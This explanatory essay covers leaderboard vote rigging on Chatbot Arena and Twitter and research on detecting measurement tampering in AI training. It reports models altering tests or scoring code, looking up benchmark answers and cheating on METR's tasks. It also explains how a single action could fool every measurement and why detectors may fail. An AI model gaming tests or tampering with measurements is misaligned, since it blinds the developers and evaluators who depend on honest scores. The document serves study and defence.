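The attacker first has to work out which chatbots wrote the answers. Asking "Who are you?" often works, but Arena discards votes when an answer contains the chatbot's name. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study that involved Arena's developers, describes a simple alternative, which is to collect many answers to the same prompt and train a program to tell chatbots apart by the words they use. With well-chosen prompts, the program recognised most of the target chatbots with over 95% accuracy.

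Min and colleagues tried the harder task of identifying which of 25 chatbots wrote an answer, and their program was right about 79% of the time. It also worked on answers from the live site, at least for three chatbots, identifying between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers from each.

### Simulated vote rigging

Nobody in these studies cast false votes on the live site. Min and colleagues worked offline, adding false votes to about 1.7 million past votes on 129 chatbots. When attackers knew the chatbots' names and had 20,000 false votes, omnipresent attackers raised their targets by about 10 places on average, and attackers who waited for the target raised them by about 4. The next table shows how many places targets gained from about 92nd place under conditions less favourable to the attacker. It includes two omnipresent attackers, one with the full voting records and one with only the published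 scores.

| Condition | Best result from waiting for the target | Omnipresent, full records | Omnipresent, published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others add 100,000 votes | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Names unknown in half of comparisons | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Target never appears | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The last row confirms that votes on other chatbots are enough to move the target. The table also suggests that Arena would gain little by keeping its voting records secret, since the published scores work nearly as well as the records and sometimes better.

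The paper's summary claims that hundreds of false votes can improve a rank, but the average gain of 10 places took 20,000 false votes and was in the lower half of the ranking. A smaller simulation used 25 chatbots, about 23,000 honest votes and imperfect recognition. The average gain there was 5 places with full records and 3 with only the published scores.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested a rule that needs no calculation: vote for the chatbot being promoted if it appears, and otherwise for the weaker chatbot. They applied it to a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 chatbots, adding at most 10,000 false votes. The rule raised some chatbots by 15 places and brought 15 chatbots into the top five. A method that required more computation, recalculating the ranking after each vote to find the most useful next vote, raised some chatbots by 20 places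 but brought only eight into the top five. Gains of two or three places usually took less than 2% of the votes.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody adds a false vote. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two chatbots, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the whole ranking to confirm the change.

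Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes made the top two chatbots swap places in the ranking. Both were versions of GPT-4, and in both votes one of them had lost to a much weaker rival. When the researchers showed the answers to a newer chatbot, it judged that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's answer each time. The voters may have been careless, or they may have liked the other answer better.

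| Source of votes | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, general chat | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

These are worst cases. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1% of the general chat votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and in the other four sets it never changed. Random data loss is therefore much less dangerous than deliberate removal by someone who knows which votes matter.

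The small number for general chat reflects the narrow gap between those two chatbots more than the voting system as a whole. After the researchers removed every vote involving the second-placed chatbot, it took 38 votes to change the leader, and after they also removed the third, fourth and fifth, it took 63. MT-bench was more stable, perhaps because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. But it compared only six chatbots, so the leaders may just have been further apart.

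Arena also publishes ranks that allow for chance. It estimates a range for each score, and chatbots whose ranges overlap can share a rank. Under this method, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes, rather than two, to change which chatbots were in first place. That is still only 0.05% of the votes.

### How close the honest result is

In a simple majority vote, the number of false votes needed to produce a tie equals the honest voters' margin. If 1,000 honest voters split 510 to 490, it takes 20 false votes for the losing side.

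| Honest split of 1,000 votes | False votes for a tie | False share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 510 to 490 | 20 | 2% |
| 550 to 450 | 100 | 9% |
| 600 to 400 | 200 | 17% |
| 750 to 250 | 500 | 33% |

With 100,000 honest votes split 51 to 49, a tie would take 2,000 false votes, again 2% of the total. More honest votes therefore help against an attacker with a fixed number of accounts, but not against one who controls a fixed share of the voters. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (Lago, Castellana and Nemše, 2026) derives the same limit for panels of AI judges that vote yes or no. If a share α of the judges is false, the honest majority has to exceed 50% by more than α/(2(1 − α)), however large the panel is. For α = 0.1, that majority has to be above 55.6%.

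Closeness also matters in Arena's ranking, although it isn't a simple majority vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives simulated figures for the top five chatbots of the time. The researchers counted only votes in comparisons that seemed to include the target chatbot.

| Chatbots that swap places | False votes against the upper one | False votes for the lower one |
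|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 557 | 696 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 454 | 903 |
| 3rd and 4th | 3,125 | 1,236 |
| 4th and 5th | 163 | 322 |

In every row, an attacker needs fewer votes to move the chatbot with fewer honest votes. The third-placed chatbot had about 77,500 votes and the fourth had about 19,300, so pushing the third down took two and a half times as many votes as lifting the fourth. An attacker who wants to help a well-established chatbot may need fewer votes if they vote against a newer rival instead.

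The attacker also has to submit many prompts before the target appears. Raising the fifth-placed chatbot by one place took 322 votes but about 18,000 prompts, and raising it to first took 3,127 votes and about 206,000 prompts.

### Adding chatbots and choosing prompts

An attacker can also change which comparisons take place. Fleisig and colleagues trace this weakness to the Borda count, an old voting rule that ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to all the others. The Bradley-Terry ranking in effect does the same, so the choice of which candidates to compare affects the result.

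In a hypothetical ranking, three chatbots face each other equally often. B beats A 60% of the time, A beats C 80% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. B leads with an average win rate of 65%, against 60% for A. If an attacker enters two more copies of C, A's average rises to 70% and B's to 67.5%, so A takes the lead even though most people who compare the two prefer B. In Fleisig and colleagues' tests, adding 10 copies of a suitable chatbot raised one target from 19th to 4th, but most targets gained between one and seven places.

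The attacker can also write prompts that favour the target. If a chatbot is unusually good at Korean, the attacker can ask every question in Korean and vote for whichever answer is better. This doesn't require identifying the chatbots, and every vote is sincere. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding up to 10,000 real votes on prompts in the target's best language. They report that each of the three attacks could raise a chatbot by up to 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45.

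### Arena's response

Researchers told Arena about the problem in August and September 2024. In a note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. This is limited reassurance, because the omnipresent attack based on published scores was hard to detect in Min and colleagues' tests. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and a system to detect malicious users. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs.

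Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy as of 30 April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a chatbot joins the ranking. Arena also publishes its ranking code and some of its votes so that outsiders can check the results. It adjusts the calculation for how often each chatbot appears, which corrects for uneven appearances but not for dishonest voters. Only publicly available chatbots can join the ranking, which makes it harder to plant copies, though a copy of a freely downloadable chatbot might qualify.

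The policy doesn't describe any checks for coordinated voting, though Arena may have good reason to keep any such checks private. The simulations show that the way Arena calculates its rankings is easy to exploit once false votes get in, but they can't show how many would get past the safeguards in 2026.

### Blocks and reports on Twitter

Arena's voters choose between two answers, but users of Twitter, now called X, can react against a single account by unfollowing, muting, blocking or reporting it. CVE-2023-29218, an entry in the public database of security flaws kept by the American standards agency NIST, concerns the recommendation code that Twitter published in 2023. According to the entry, groups of accounts could lower a target's reputation score by coordinating these four reactions, and people did so in March and April 2023. NIST rated the attack as simple to carry out and requiring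 no special access.

The entry has been labeled "disputed" since June 2023. The company replied that letting these reactions affect its ranking was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability", but did not deny that a coordinated group could lower someone's reputation. The entry doesn't state how many accounts took part or how far any score fell, so it is evidence of a method of attack but not of how much harm it did.

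The company's reason for counting such reactions is easy to understand. If many unrelated people block an account, it is probably sending spam or abuse, and a program that ignored them would keep recommending it. Reports are also rare, so they need a large weight to have any effect. Consider an invented site that scores each post as

likes − 100 × reports.

A post with 300 likes and one report scores 200, because each like adds one point and each report subtracts 100. If a report subtracted only one point, the score would be 299, and a real complaint would have almost no effect. But with the larger weight, three people can bring the score to zero by reporting a post that 300 people liked.

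Reports on this site are rare, but each one has a large effect, and anyone with an account can send one. A designer who judged the risk by how much reports contribute to the average score would overlook this.

The site could cap the total effect of reports, as the Colombian poverty formula capped the points for each item. If reports could remove at most 100 points, the post with 300 likes would never fall below 200. But the cap would also protect a popular post that really was abusive.

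### Why single reactions reveal so little

A site can't check a block the way it could check a thermometer reading against the air temperature, because someone really did press the button, and the site can't see whether they did it out of annoyance or because a group asked them to. On Arena, a vote for the weaker chatbot may be an attack, a mistake or a matter of taste. The Korean prompts are an even harder case, because the attacker gives an honest opinion of each answer and manipulates only the choice of questions.

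A site can detect coordination only by comparing many reactions. Even then, honest, unplanned reactions can look much like an organised campaign. For example, if a well-known person posts something offensive, thousands of people may independently block them within the hour.

### Identity checks and rate limits

A rate limit restricts how many votes each account can cast in a given time. If the limit were 100 a day, an attacker who needed 20,000 votes could use one account for 200 days or 200 accounts for one day. The limit protects a ranking only if accounts are hard to obtain. At a hypothetical 10 cents each, the 200 accounts would cost $20. If the site required a phone number and the price rose to $5 each, they would cost $1,000.

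The number of prompts an attacker needs also depends on the method. Min and colleagues thought daily limits could largely stop attackers who vote only when their target appears, since they might need more than 10,000 prompts to raise it one place. Omnipresent attackers use every prompt, so the same limit restricts them less.

Identity checks make accounts more expensive, but they also discourage honest visitors. If half of those visitors leave rather than log in, half as many false votes can overturn the same majority. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concludes that Arena's combined safeguards substantially increase the cost of an attack. On a site like Twitter, identity checks would be less effective against a campaign by real people, each with one genuine account.

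### Discounting accounts that vote alike

A site can instead give less weight to accounts whose reactions resemble each other. In a standard statistical model, n votes with the same correlation ρ between every pair carry as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. If 1,000 accounts have a correlation of only 0.05, they count as about 20. Lago and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli that nine AI judges on one panel provided about two independent votes' worth of information, so the reduction can be large even without an attack.

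Discounting votes from accounts that tend to agree makes a large group of accounts controlled by one attacker much less useful. But honest people who speak the same language or share a hobby also tend to agree, so the site would discount their votes too. An attacker could reduce the correlation by giving each account different tasks and adding random votes, though this would leave fewer votes to manipulate the ranking. None of the studies of Arena measured how well such discounting works.

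### Detecting unusual votes

Min and colleagues tested three ways of detecting false votes. The simplest looks for accounts that give the same response many times in a row, as an attacker's account would if it abstained until the target appeared. Ignoring an account's next 200 votes after 100 identical responses removed about 80% of that attacker's gain. Attackers can avoid this check by voting at random while they wait.

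A second check tests whether an account's votes are too unlikely to have come from an ordinary user. It caught the random voters and the omnipresent attackers who used full records. But when those omnipresent attackers cast about 20% of their votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, and they lost less than 15% of their gain in rank. The attack based on published scores was hard to detect even without these normal votes.

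The third method filters individual votes instead of accounts, so it also works against someone who spreads votes over many accounts. It discards a vote if the losing chatbot's expected chance of winning was above a chosen limit. The table shows how many places three kinds of attacker gained.

| Limit | Abstains until the target appears | Omnipresent, full records | Omnipresent, published scores |
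|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 70% | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Even the strictest limit leaves the omnipresent attackers with more than half their gain. It also distorts honest results. If a chatbot should win 75 of 100 comparisons, the 70% limit discards all 25 honest losses and makes it look unbeatable. The two votes that decided first place in Huang and colleagues' data were upsets of this kind, so such a filter could change a ranking's leader even when nobody has cheated.

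Castle reports that Reddit, a discussion site, said in July 2026 that it was cancelling nearly two million fake votes a day, not counting the ones it missed. Detection can also come too late. In June, Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial plays and moved a song from first to fourth in its American chart, but a betting site had already paid out on the original result. Waiting a few days before counting new votes would give a site time to find connected accounts, but its ranking would be slower to reflect real changes, such as a new chatbot that is better than the rest or an account that has just begun sending spam.

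## Detecting tampered measurements in AI training

Outsiders cast the false votes on Arena, but an AI system in training can itself corrupt the measurements its developers rely on. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and a program rewards the attempts that score well. If they reward a coding model for passing tests, the model may learn to alter the tests instead of writing code that works. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) use the term "measurement tampering" for cases where a system subverts several measurements at once so that they show a good outcome that never happened. They built four datasets for comparing ways to detect it.

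### Models that exploit their own tests

In 2023 the researchers had to construct their examples of tampering. Evaluators have since caught real models exploiting tests, and NIST published a list of cases in November 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw models change the tests or the scoring code. Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more.

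NIST counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule. The score then no longer measures the intended skill, and models that follow the instructions look worse by comparison.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out as cheating. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

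| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not reported |

A regulator missing a pollution reading can assume the worst or ignore the gap, and METR has similar options when a model cheats on a task. It can count every cheating attempt as a failure, although the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. It can also leave the attempts out, but this removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. Both estimates also depend on METR noticing the cheating, because any cheating it misses counts as a success.

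METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests testers would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might only have become better at avoiding detection.

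### Trusted and untrusted examples

Roger and colleagues took their problem from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a program that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show. The owner wants to know whether the program's prediction is based on the diamond staying in the vault or on someone tampering with the cameras so that it only appears to stay.

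Each example in the datasets consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome, and a label that records whether the outcome occurred. One set of examples is trusted because people understand what happened well enough to rule out tampering, so every measurement agrees with the truth. In the other, untrusted set, all the measurements may be "yes" even though the outcome did not occur. A developer might have both kinds of data after first training a model to imitate people, when its actions are easy to follow, and then using reinforcement learning, which can make them hard to follow.

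An untrusted example with all good measurements is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it didn't. The detector has to tell them apart without access to the true labels for the untrusted set. Its score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### One diamond, five programs

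The first dataset represents ARC's vault as short computer programs. Each program begins with a diamond in a list called the vault. A "protector" and then a "robber" change the list. The program ends with three measurements: the highest shine of any item in the vault, the highest hardness, and a printout of the contents. The measurements are good if they match what a diamond would produce.

| What the program does | Shine | Hardness | Printout | Diamond still there |
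|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | good | good | good | yes |
| Robber empties the vault | bad | bad | bad | no |
| Protector adds shiny glass; robber takes the glass | good | good | good | yes |
| Protector adds a hard rock and overrides the shine and printout functions; robber takes the diamond | good | good | good | no |
| Protector only adds the hard rock; robber takes the diamond | bad | good | bad | no |

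The first four programs come from Roger and colleagues, and the last is an invented variation. The program with the glass is a real positive and the one with the overrides is a fake positive, but their measurements are identical, so a residual check like the one on power grids would pass both. A detector also has to use the program's text to tell them apart.

The researchers wrote 29 simple templates and 76 harder ones for the protector's and robber's actions. Trusted programs use only the simple templates, which can't produce a fake positive. The dataset comes in eight versions, each with 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs for training. The untrusted programs include 8,000 real positives, 2,000 fake positives and 3,000 with mixed measurements. In the other 7,000, all three measurements are bad.

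### Stories, rewritten texts and faulty functions

The second dataset contains 3,825 training stories written by OpenAI's GPT-4. In each, an AI must earn a certain profit by a deadline and describes its plan. The three measurements are GPT-4's judgments of what an auditor would find by looking at the bank's website, phoning the bank and following up the transactions. The true label is GPT-4's judgment of whether the money would really be there. In some stories the AI plans to deceive the auditor instead of earning the money. In others it earns the money through hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering but leaves the measurements accurate. The trusted stories are all in very simple English.

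The text properties dataset, with 5,313 training examples, is more contrived. Each example has a passage and a list of rules for rewriting it, such as adding a rant if the passage is technical. The detector has to determine whether the last rule's condition holds. If it does, that rule adds positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film, and three measurements record whether the rewritten text contains each of these. Other rules can add similar things, so the text may pass all three measurements even when the last rule's condition is false.

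Of these three datasets, function correctness is the closest to ordinary programming and the largest, with 113,560 training examples. The model reads a problem, a function meant to solve it and between five and ten tests. The measurements show which tests the function passes, and the true label shows whether it is correct. Trusted functions have at most four lines. Nothing in this dataset interferes with the tests, so a fake positive is a wrong function that passes all its tests. For instance, a function that should add two numbers but only doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

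### How the detectors work

All the methods use a language model that can predict the measurements from the text. To predict them well, the model may have to compute whether the diamond is still there. If it does, the answer is somewhere in its internal numbers, and most of the methods try to find it with a probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers.

Roger and colleagues compared their methods with two simple baselines. One trains the model only on the trusted set, where good measurements always mean a good outcome. The other trains it to predict the measurements on all examples, and works only if the model is less confident about fake positives than about real ones.

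Probing for evidence of tampering uses examples with mixed measurements. If the hardness is good but the shine is bad, something has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers train the probe to separate untrusted examples with mixed measurements from trusted examples, leaving out all other examples. They then apply it to untrusted examples where all the measurements are good. In the table of programs, the probe would learn from the program that only adds a rock and would then have to recognise the one that also overrides two functions. It can do this if the model represents partial and complete tampering in similar ways.

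Dirtiness probing trains a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones, using only examples whose measurements are all good. Most of the untrusted examples are real positives, so the probe isn't learning to detect tampering directly. But if fake positives differ more from the trusted examples than real positives do, the probe will be more certain that the fake ones are untrusted.

Probing after concept erasure, or PACE, first removes the information about whether the measurements look good. A made-up model with only two internal numbers, a and b, shows why this can help. The number a is 1 if all the measurements are good, and b is 1 if the diamond is there. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, 0), and an emptied vault is (0, 0). On the trusted set, a and b are always equal, so a probe trained there may rely on a and mistake every fake positive for a real one.

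Suppose a fraction f of the untrusted positives are fake, and the vault is empty in all the untrusted negatives. The average difference between the two groups is (1, 1 − f). PACE removes everything that varies in this direction, which leaves only

b − (1 − f)a.

This equals f for a real positive, 0 for an emptied vault and −(1 − f) for a fake positive. If f is 0.2, the values are 0.2, 0 and −0.8, so a probe that learns from the trusted set to rate 0.2 above 0 will give the fake positive the lowest rating. But if f is close to zero, real positives look almost the same as an emptied vault, and the probe has little to learn from. This may explain why PACE beat the other probes on the diamond dataset only when fake positives were common compared with real ones.

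Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. The model learns to predict each measurement using all the examples, but learns to predict whether all the measurements will be good without using the untrusted positives. The researchers hoped this second prediction would then depend on the diamond rather than on clues about tampering.

### Results in 2023

The ceiling for each dataset is the score of a probe trained on the true labels. The second column below shows how well the model could predict whether all the measurements would be good, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

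| Dataset | Predicting the measurements | Telling real from fake positives |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | Four methods beat the baselines; evidence of tampering scores 0.93, dirtiness 0.91 and exclusion 0.89 |
| Generated stories | 0.91 | Evidence of tampering does best, ahead of dirtiness and PACE; exclusion does poorly |
| Text properties | 0.75 | Evidence of tampering and dirtiness beat the baselines but stay well below the ceiling |
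| Function correctness | 0.80 | No method beats the baselines, which are far below the ceiling |

Roger and colleagues describe the best diamond results as close to the ceiling in their summary and discussion, but they write in the detailed results that no method comes close. Their post about the work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, supports the less favourable description.

The results also cast doubt on the reasoning behind exclusion fine-tuning. A simpler version that didn't train on the untrusted positives scored 0.90, so training on their separate measurements seems to add nothing.

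Even a score of 0.93 leaves many errors. Suppose the ratings of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width. To let through only 5% of the fakes, a developer would have to reject about a third of the real positives. Of the 8,000 real and 2,000 fake positives in the diamond dataset, about 5,400 real and 100 fake would remain, which would cut the share of fakes from 20% to under 2%. In training, this may be worth losing a third of the real positives, because withholding a reward from some good work does little harm. A lender would probably not accept turning away a third of its good applicants.

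Developers would also have to choose the cut-off without true labels. On the diamond dataset, the researchers fitted two bell curves to the combined ratings of all the positives and aimed to let through 5% of the fakes. In practice, 3.8% got through for evidence of tampering and 3.5% for dirtiness. The researchers warn that choosing a cut-off could be harder with real data, where the fakes may not form a single group.

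### Later detectors

*ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) reports strong performance on the tampering task and calls it a positive early sign. Its method trains several classifiers on data where different explanations always coincide, as "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are good" do on the trusted set. It encourages the classifiers to disagree confidently on selected new examples, so that each settles on a different explanation. The developer still has to determine which classifier tracks the diamond.

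Other researchers look for unusual processing inside a model, whatever its cause. The research group EleutherAI tested this approach on "quirky" models, which it had trained to behave differently in different contexts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports that detection worked well on some tasks but not all. The researchers assumed that anomalous behaviour is a statistical outlier, and took many of their methods from outlier detection.

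The results also depended on the model. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, detection on tasks other than arithmetic became much worse when the researchers replaced Mistral 7B with Llama 3.1 8B and trained it the same way. The two kinds of context were less distinct inside Llama, which explained the difference well. In an earlier post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, the group's new methods did not consistently beat simpler ones, though judging whole batches of examples together improved detection.

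*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much better results on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The method makes many small random changes to the model and measures how its error changes on a set of trusted examples and on the example being checked. If the errors rise and fall together, the model is probably processing the examples in the same way. If not, the method flags the example. It scored at least 0.98 on several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models altered to hide the backdoor from other detectors.

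That success may not carry over to tampering. Keenan and colleagues found preliminary evidence that their method also flags examples unlike the trusted ones. In Roger and colleagues' problem, the real positives in the untrusted set are also unlike the trusted examples, so a detector that flags all such examples would reject the real positives along with the fakes.

### One action that fools every sensor

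Probing for evidence of tampering works only if some attempts fail. Roger and colleagues give the example of two cameras watching the vault. If an AI system takes over only one, the pictures won't match. If it takes over both but produces an unconvincing picture, the owner can also see that something is wrong.

In a hypothetical calculation, the diamond is gone and a system tries to make every measurement look good. The table shows how often it succeeds with all of them and how often it succeeds with only some, which leaves visible evidence.

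| Chance of success | Measurements | Fools all | Fools only some |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for each, independently | 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 90% for each, independently | 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 99% for each, independently | 3 | 97% | 3% |
| 90% with one action that affects all | 3 or 10 | 90% | 0% |

Extra measurements make complete success rarer and leave more evidence if the system has to tamper with each one separately, but they don't help if a single action affects them all. In the diamond dataset, for example, the program can replace the whole vault with a fake that appears to contain a diamond. Two cameras might share a weakness if one computer stores both recordings, as might five separate thermometers that share a database.

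The table also shows that a more skilled system leaves less evidence. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because it rewards tampering only when it succeeds on every measurement, so examples of partial tampering may become scarce just when developers need them. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write such examples themselves, or that a model could be trained in a safe test environment where inconsistent measurements are penalized less than usual.

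Mixed measurements help detect tampering only if they rarely have other causes. In the vault, they almost always mean that something interfered, but a function that passes nine tests and fails the tenth usually just has a bug. Roger and colleagues think this may be one reason their methods failed on the function correctness dataset.

Developers also need outcomes they can measure in several ways soon after the system acts. Roger and colleagues mention a power plant run by an AI that might buy electricity or hack the meters instead of generating power. Independent measurements could reveal either. For research whose value becomes clear only years later, developers may have nothing reliable to measure in time.

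### From easy cases to hard ones

A detector that works perfectly on the trusted set may have learned only to recognize positive measurements, because the measurements in that set always match the outcome. In the generated stories, some probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, which means they rated fake positives above real ones. Some feature that indicated success in the simple stories must have been more common among the fakes in the harder stories.

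A variant of the stories exposed a similar weakness in the best method. When Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent and whether there would be evidence of tampering, probing for evidence of tampering stopped working. The probe had apparently learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether tampering took place, and such a detector would miss the most successful tampering. Retraining the whole model from its original state worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95. But the researchers could compare the versions only because they had the true labels, which a developer facing real tampering wouldn't have.

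*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post by the same team, compares the problem to one studied at OpenAI, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. In both cases, the people in charge can't correctly label the examples that matter most.

There is some evidence that detectors work on new cases. On the diamond dataset, they did about as well on templates not used in training as on familiar ones, and replacing the programs' keywords with random letters had little effect on their performance. But the same researchers wrote all the templates, so the new ones may resemble the old ones more than a future model's tampering would.

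The datasets are also easier than the problem they represent. Asking a large language model for the truth would solve at least some of them, since that is how the researchers labelled the stories. They used smaller models and avoided asking them for the truth directly, in order to imitate a future system that has information people lack. If asked, such a system might answer with what people would believe, because its training text contains no examples of people knowing better.

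Roger and colleagues used fixed examples, so no system in their study had an incentive to avoid detection. If developers rewarded a model for passing the detector, the detector's rating would become another proxy, and the detector's accuracy on fixed examples wouldn't show how long it would stay accurate. The researchers recommend testing this with models that have an incentive to avoid being flagged.

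### What an owner can use against outsiders

A weather station operator could use parts of this approach. Days when a technician checked the thermometer could serve as the trusted set, and days when its readings were inconsistent with the humidity sensor's could give a detector examples of interference. The station also needs measurements that no single action can corrupt, since a person could heat the thermometer just as a model could tamper with its own measurements.

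But these detectors rely on a description of what happened. In the vault dataset, they have access to the whole program, including the lines that override the measurements, and a developer can usually record what a model does during training. Météo-France has no record of what a stranger did beside the fence. A developer can also use the detector to train the model not to tamper, an option the owner of a thermometer doesn't have with members of the public.

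Even in AI training, the best method can go wrong when other people tamper with the measurements. Suppose hackers attack the cameras and the AI system successfully defends them. The diamond is safe, but the attack could easily have left evidence of tampering, just as a successful attack could. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't tell these cases apart, so it might penalise a system for protecting the vault. Their diamond test doesn't measure this, because they removed programs in which the diamond was still there but at least one measurement would have been good even without it.

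The scores also cover only falsely good measurements. That makes sense for a model rewarded for good measurements, but an outsider, like the competitor who switches off a factory's pollution monitor, may want falsely bad ones. In some of the stories, hackers try to make it look as though the AI missed its profit target. The score leaves out the stories where they succeed, because the measurements are bad.

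Outside attacks may also be too rare to learn from. The evidence probe had 3,000 programs with mixed measurements in each version of the diamond dataset, while the suspicion of tampering at Charles de Gaulle is based on two warm evenings.
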